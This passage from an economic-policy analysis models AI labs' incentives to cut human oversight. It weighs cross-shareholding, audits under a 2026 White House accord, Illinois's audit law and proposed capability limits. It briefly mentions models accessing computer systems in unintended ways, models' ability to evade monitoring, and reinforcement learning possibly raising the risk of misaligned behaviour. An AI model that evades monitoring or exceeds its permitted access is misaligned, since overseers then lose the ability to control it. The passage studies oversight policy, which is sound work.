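If the competitors own part of each other, each loses when the other does. Suppose each firm holds 22 percent of the other and its managers try to maximize their owners' total return. When one firm cuts oversight alone, its owners get 8.33 and the other firm's owners get 6.67, the same as if the firm that cut oversight had returned 17 percent of its gain. The effective weight on the rival's profit falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

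The shareholding can work without anyone defining or inspecting oversight. It weakens the two firms' motive for every other wasteful contest between them, but also their motive to compete on price. It does little about a chief executive who likes to win. If managers' bonuses still depend on beating the other firm, the shareholding has probably not changed their behaviour.

If a competitor fears what its rival would do with a lead, the remedy is to make a lead harder to use. When fear alone explains a weight of 0.5, the competitor thinks a lead is certain to be used against whoever is behind, and its estimate of that probability has to fall from 1 to one third. Security guarantees or limits on what a leader may do with its technology might lower it enough, but only if the competitor believes in them. An analyst can check whether the competitor is reassured by repeating the choice test from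 the previous section. If it will still give up 1 to take 4 from its rival, it has not been reassured.

### Audits under the White House accord and in Illinois

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of checks: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline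 for the auditors to finish.

An audit makes it more likely that someone notices a cut, but it doesn't change c or t by itself. Detection matters if a fine follows or if rivals respond, since quick detection helps sustain cooperation when competitors meet repeatedly. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and, as it stands, doesn't address human oversight of delegated work. Its controls concern what models do, such as accessing computer systems in unintended ways, and a company could probably satisfy them with automated monitoring and no human reviewers.

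刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports OpenAI's estimate that automated monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A competitor could therefore be tempted to cut automated monitoring as well as human oversight.

In the model's terms, openness can itself transfer something to a rival, so auditors may not be able to publish what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that publishing his company's training results shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,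 2026).

This is less of an obstacle for a standard of human oversight. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. A firm deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to know whether its rival has done so, and an auditor can report that without revealing how the rival trains its models.

According to the accord, its steps may one day become law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Illinois already has a law, signed in July, that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A company can't drop a legal duty as easily as a pledge when a rival pulls ahead. Still, the audits would raise the threshold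 to 0.5 only if they tested human oversight and if failing them added at least 1 to the expected cost of cutting oversight.

### Agreed limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a lab that broke it.

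Such a limit would mainly lower the transfer, t. A lab that drops human review to develop AI faster gains less if it has to stop at the same point as everyone else. Lowering t from 4 to 3.33 would be enough in the running example. But below the limit, labs would still compete on products and prices, and they could cut human review as before. The limit's link to monitoring bears most directly on human oversight, because a lab that could no longer monitor its models would have to wait.

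A limit that makes a disaster less likely or less severe could also lead competitors to cut oversight. With a shared harm, h, of 4, the threshold is 0.625, and competitors with a weight of 0.5 keep oversight. If the limit lowered h to 1 and changed nothing else, the threshold would fall to 0.4, both would cut oversight, and each would end up with 3 instead of 10. If the limit also lowered t to 3, the threshold would be 0.75 and both would keep oversight. A limit on capability therefore has to reduce the reward for speed as well as the danger.

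Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan offers to work on shared measures and says that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but sees three drawbacks in using perplexity as the limit. One is that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, not the later reinforcement learning, in which rewards teach it to solve problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which did about equally well on the first stage but had capability scores of 127 and 149.

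Kaplan's other two objections, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports them, are that a lab could make its score look worse with almost no effort and without weakening its AI, and that a limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. In the model, his first objection and the one about scores mean that t would fall by less than the limit's designers intended. The objection about reinforcement learning means that the race might move to a more dangerous kind of training. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

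Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that labs would keep discovering better training methods they weren't allowed to use, so a lab that broke the agreement could advance very quickly. The transfer from breaking the limit would then rise the longer everyone kept to it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would like it to restrict the build-up of unused methods too.

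### Rivals outside the rules

Any of these rules may not cover some competitors. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The usual objection is that firms outside the rules will keep cutting oversight and the firms bound by them will fall behind. OpenAI makes a related argument for shared rules, and says that pausing its own training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

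The running example supports half of this objection. Suppose a rule makes A keep oversight but leaves B free to cut it. B's incentive is unchanged, so B cuts and gets 9, while A gets 6. Without the rule, both would cut and get 5 each. The rule therefore leaves A with more money, even though B still cuts.

But A will lobby to repeal the rule, because at a weight of 0.5 its utility is 1.5 with the rule and 2.5 without it. When a firm says it can't afford oversight while rivals cut it, the regulator should ask whether keeping oversight would lose the firm money or only its position relative to rivals. With a transfer of 6, A would lose money too, since it would get 4 by keeping oversight and 5 by cutting it.

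The remedies differ in whom they cover. A country can apply liability or a minimum standard to every firm that sells there, including foreign ones, but not to another government's own AI projects. Shared ownership affects only the firms involved, and a windfall clause that needs every signature fails if anyone refuses to sign. Regulators could also release A from the rule whenever B cuts. Some AI companies' safety policies have similar clauses about rivals. This would end A's complaint, and A would get 5 instead of 6.
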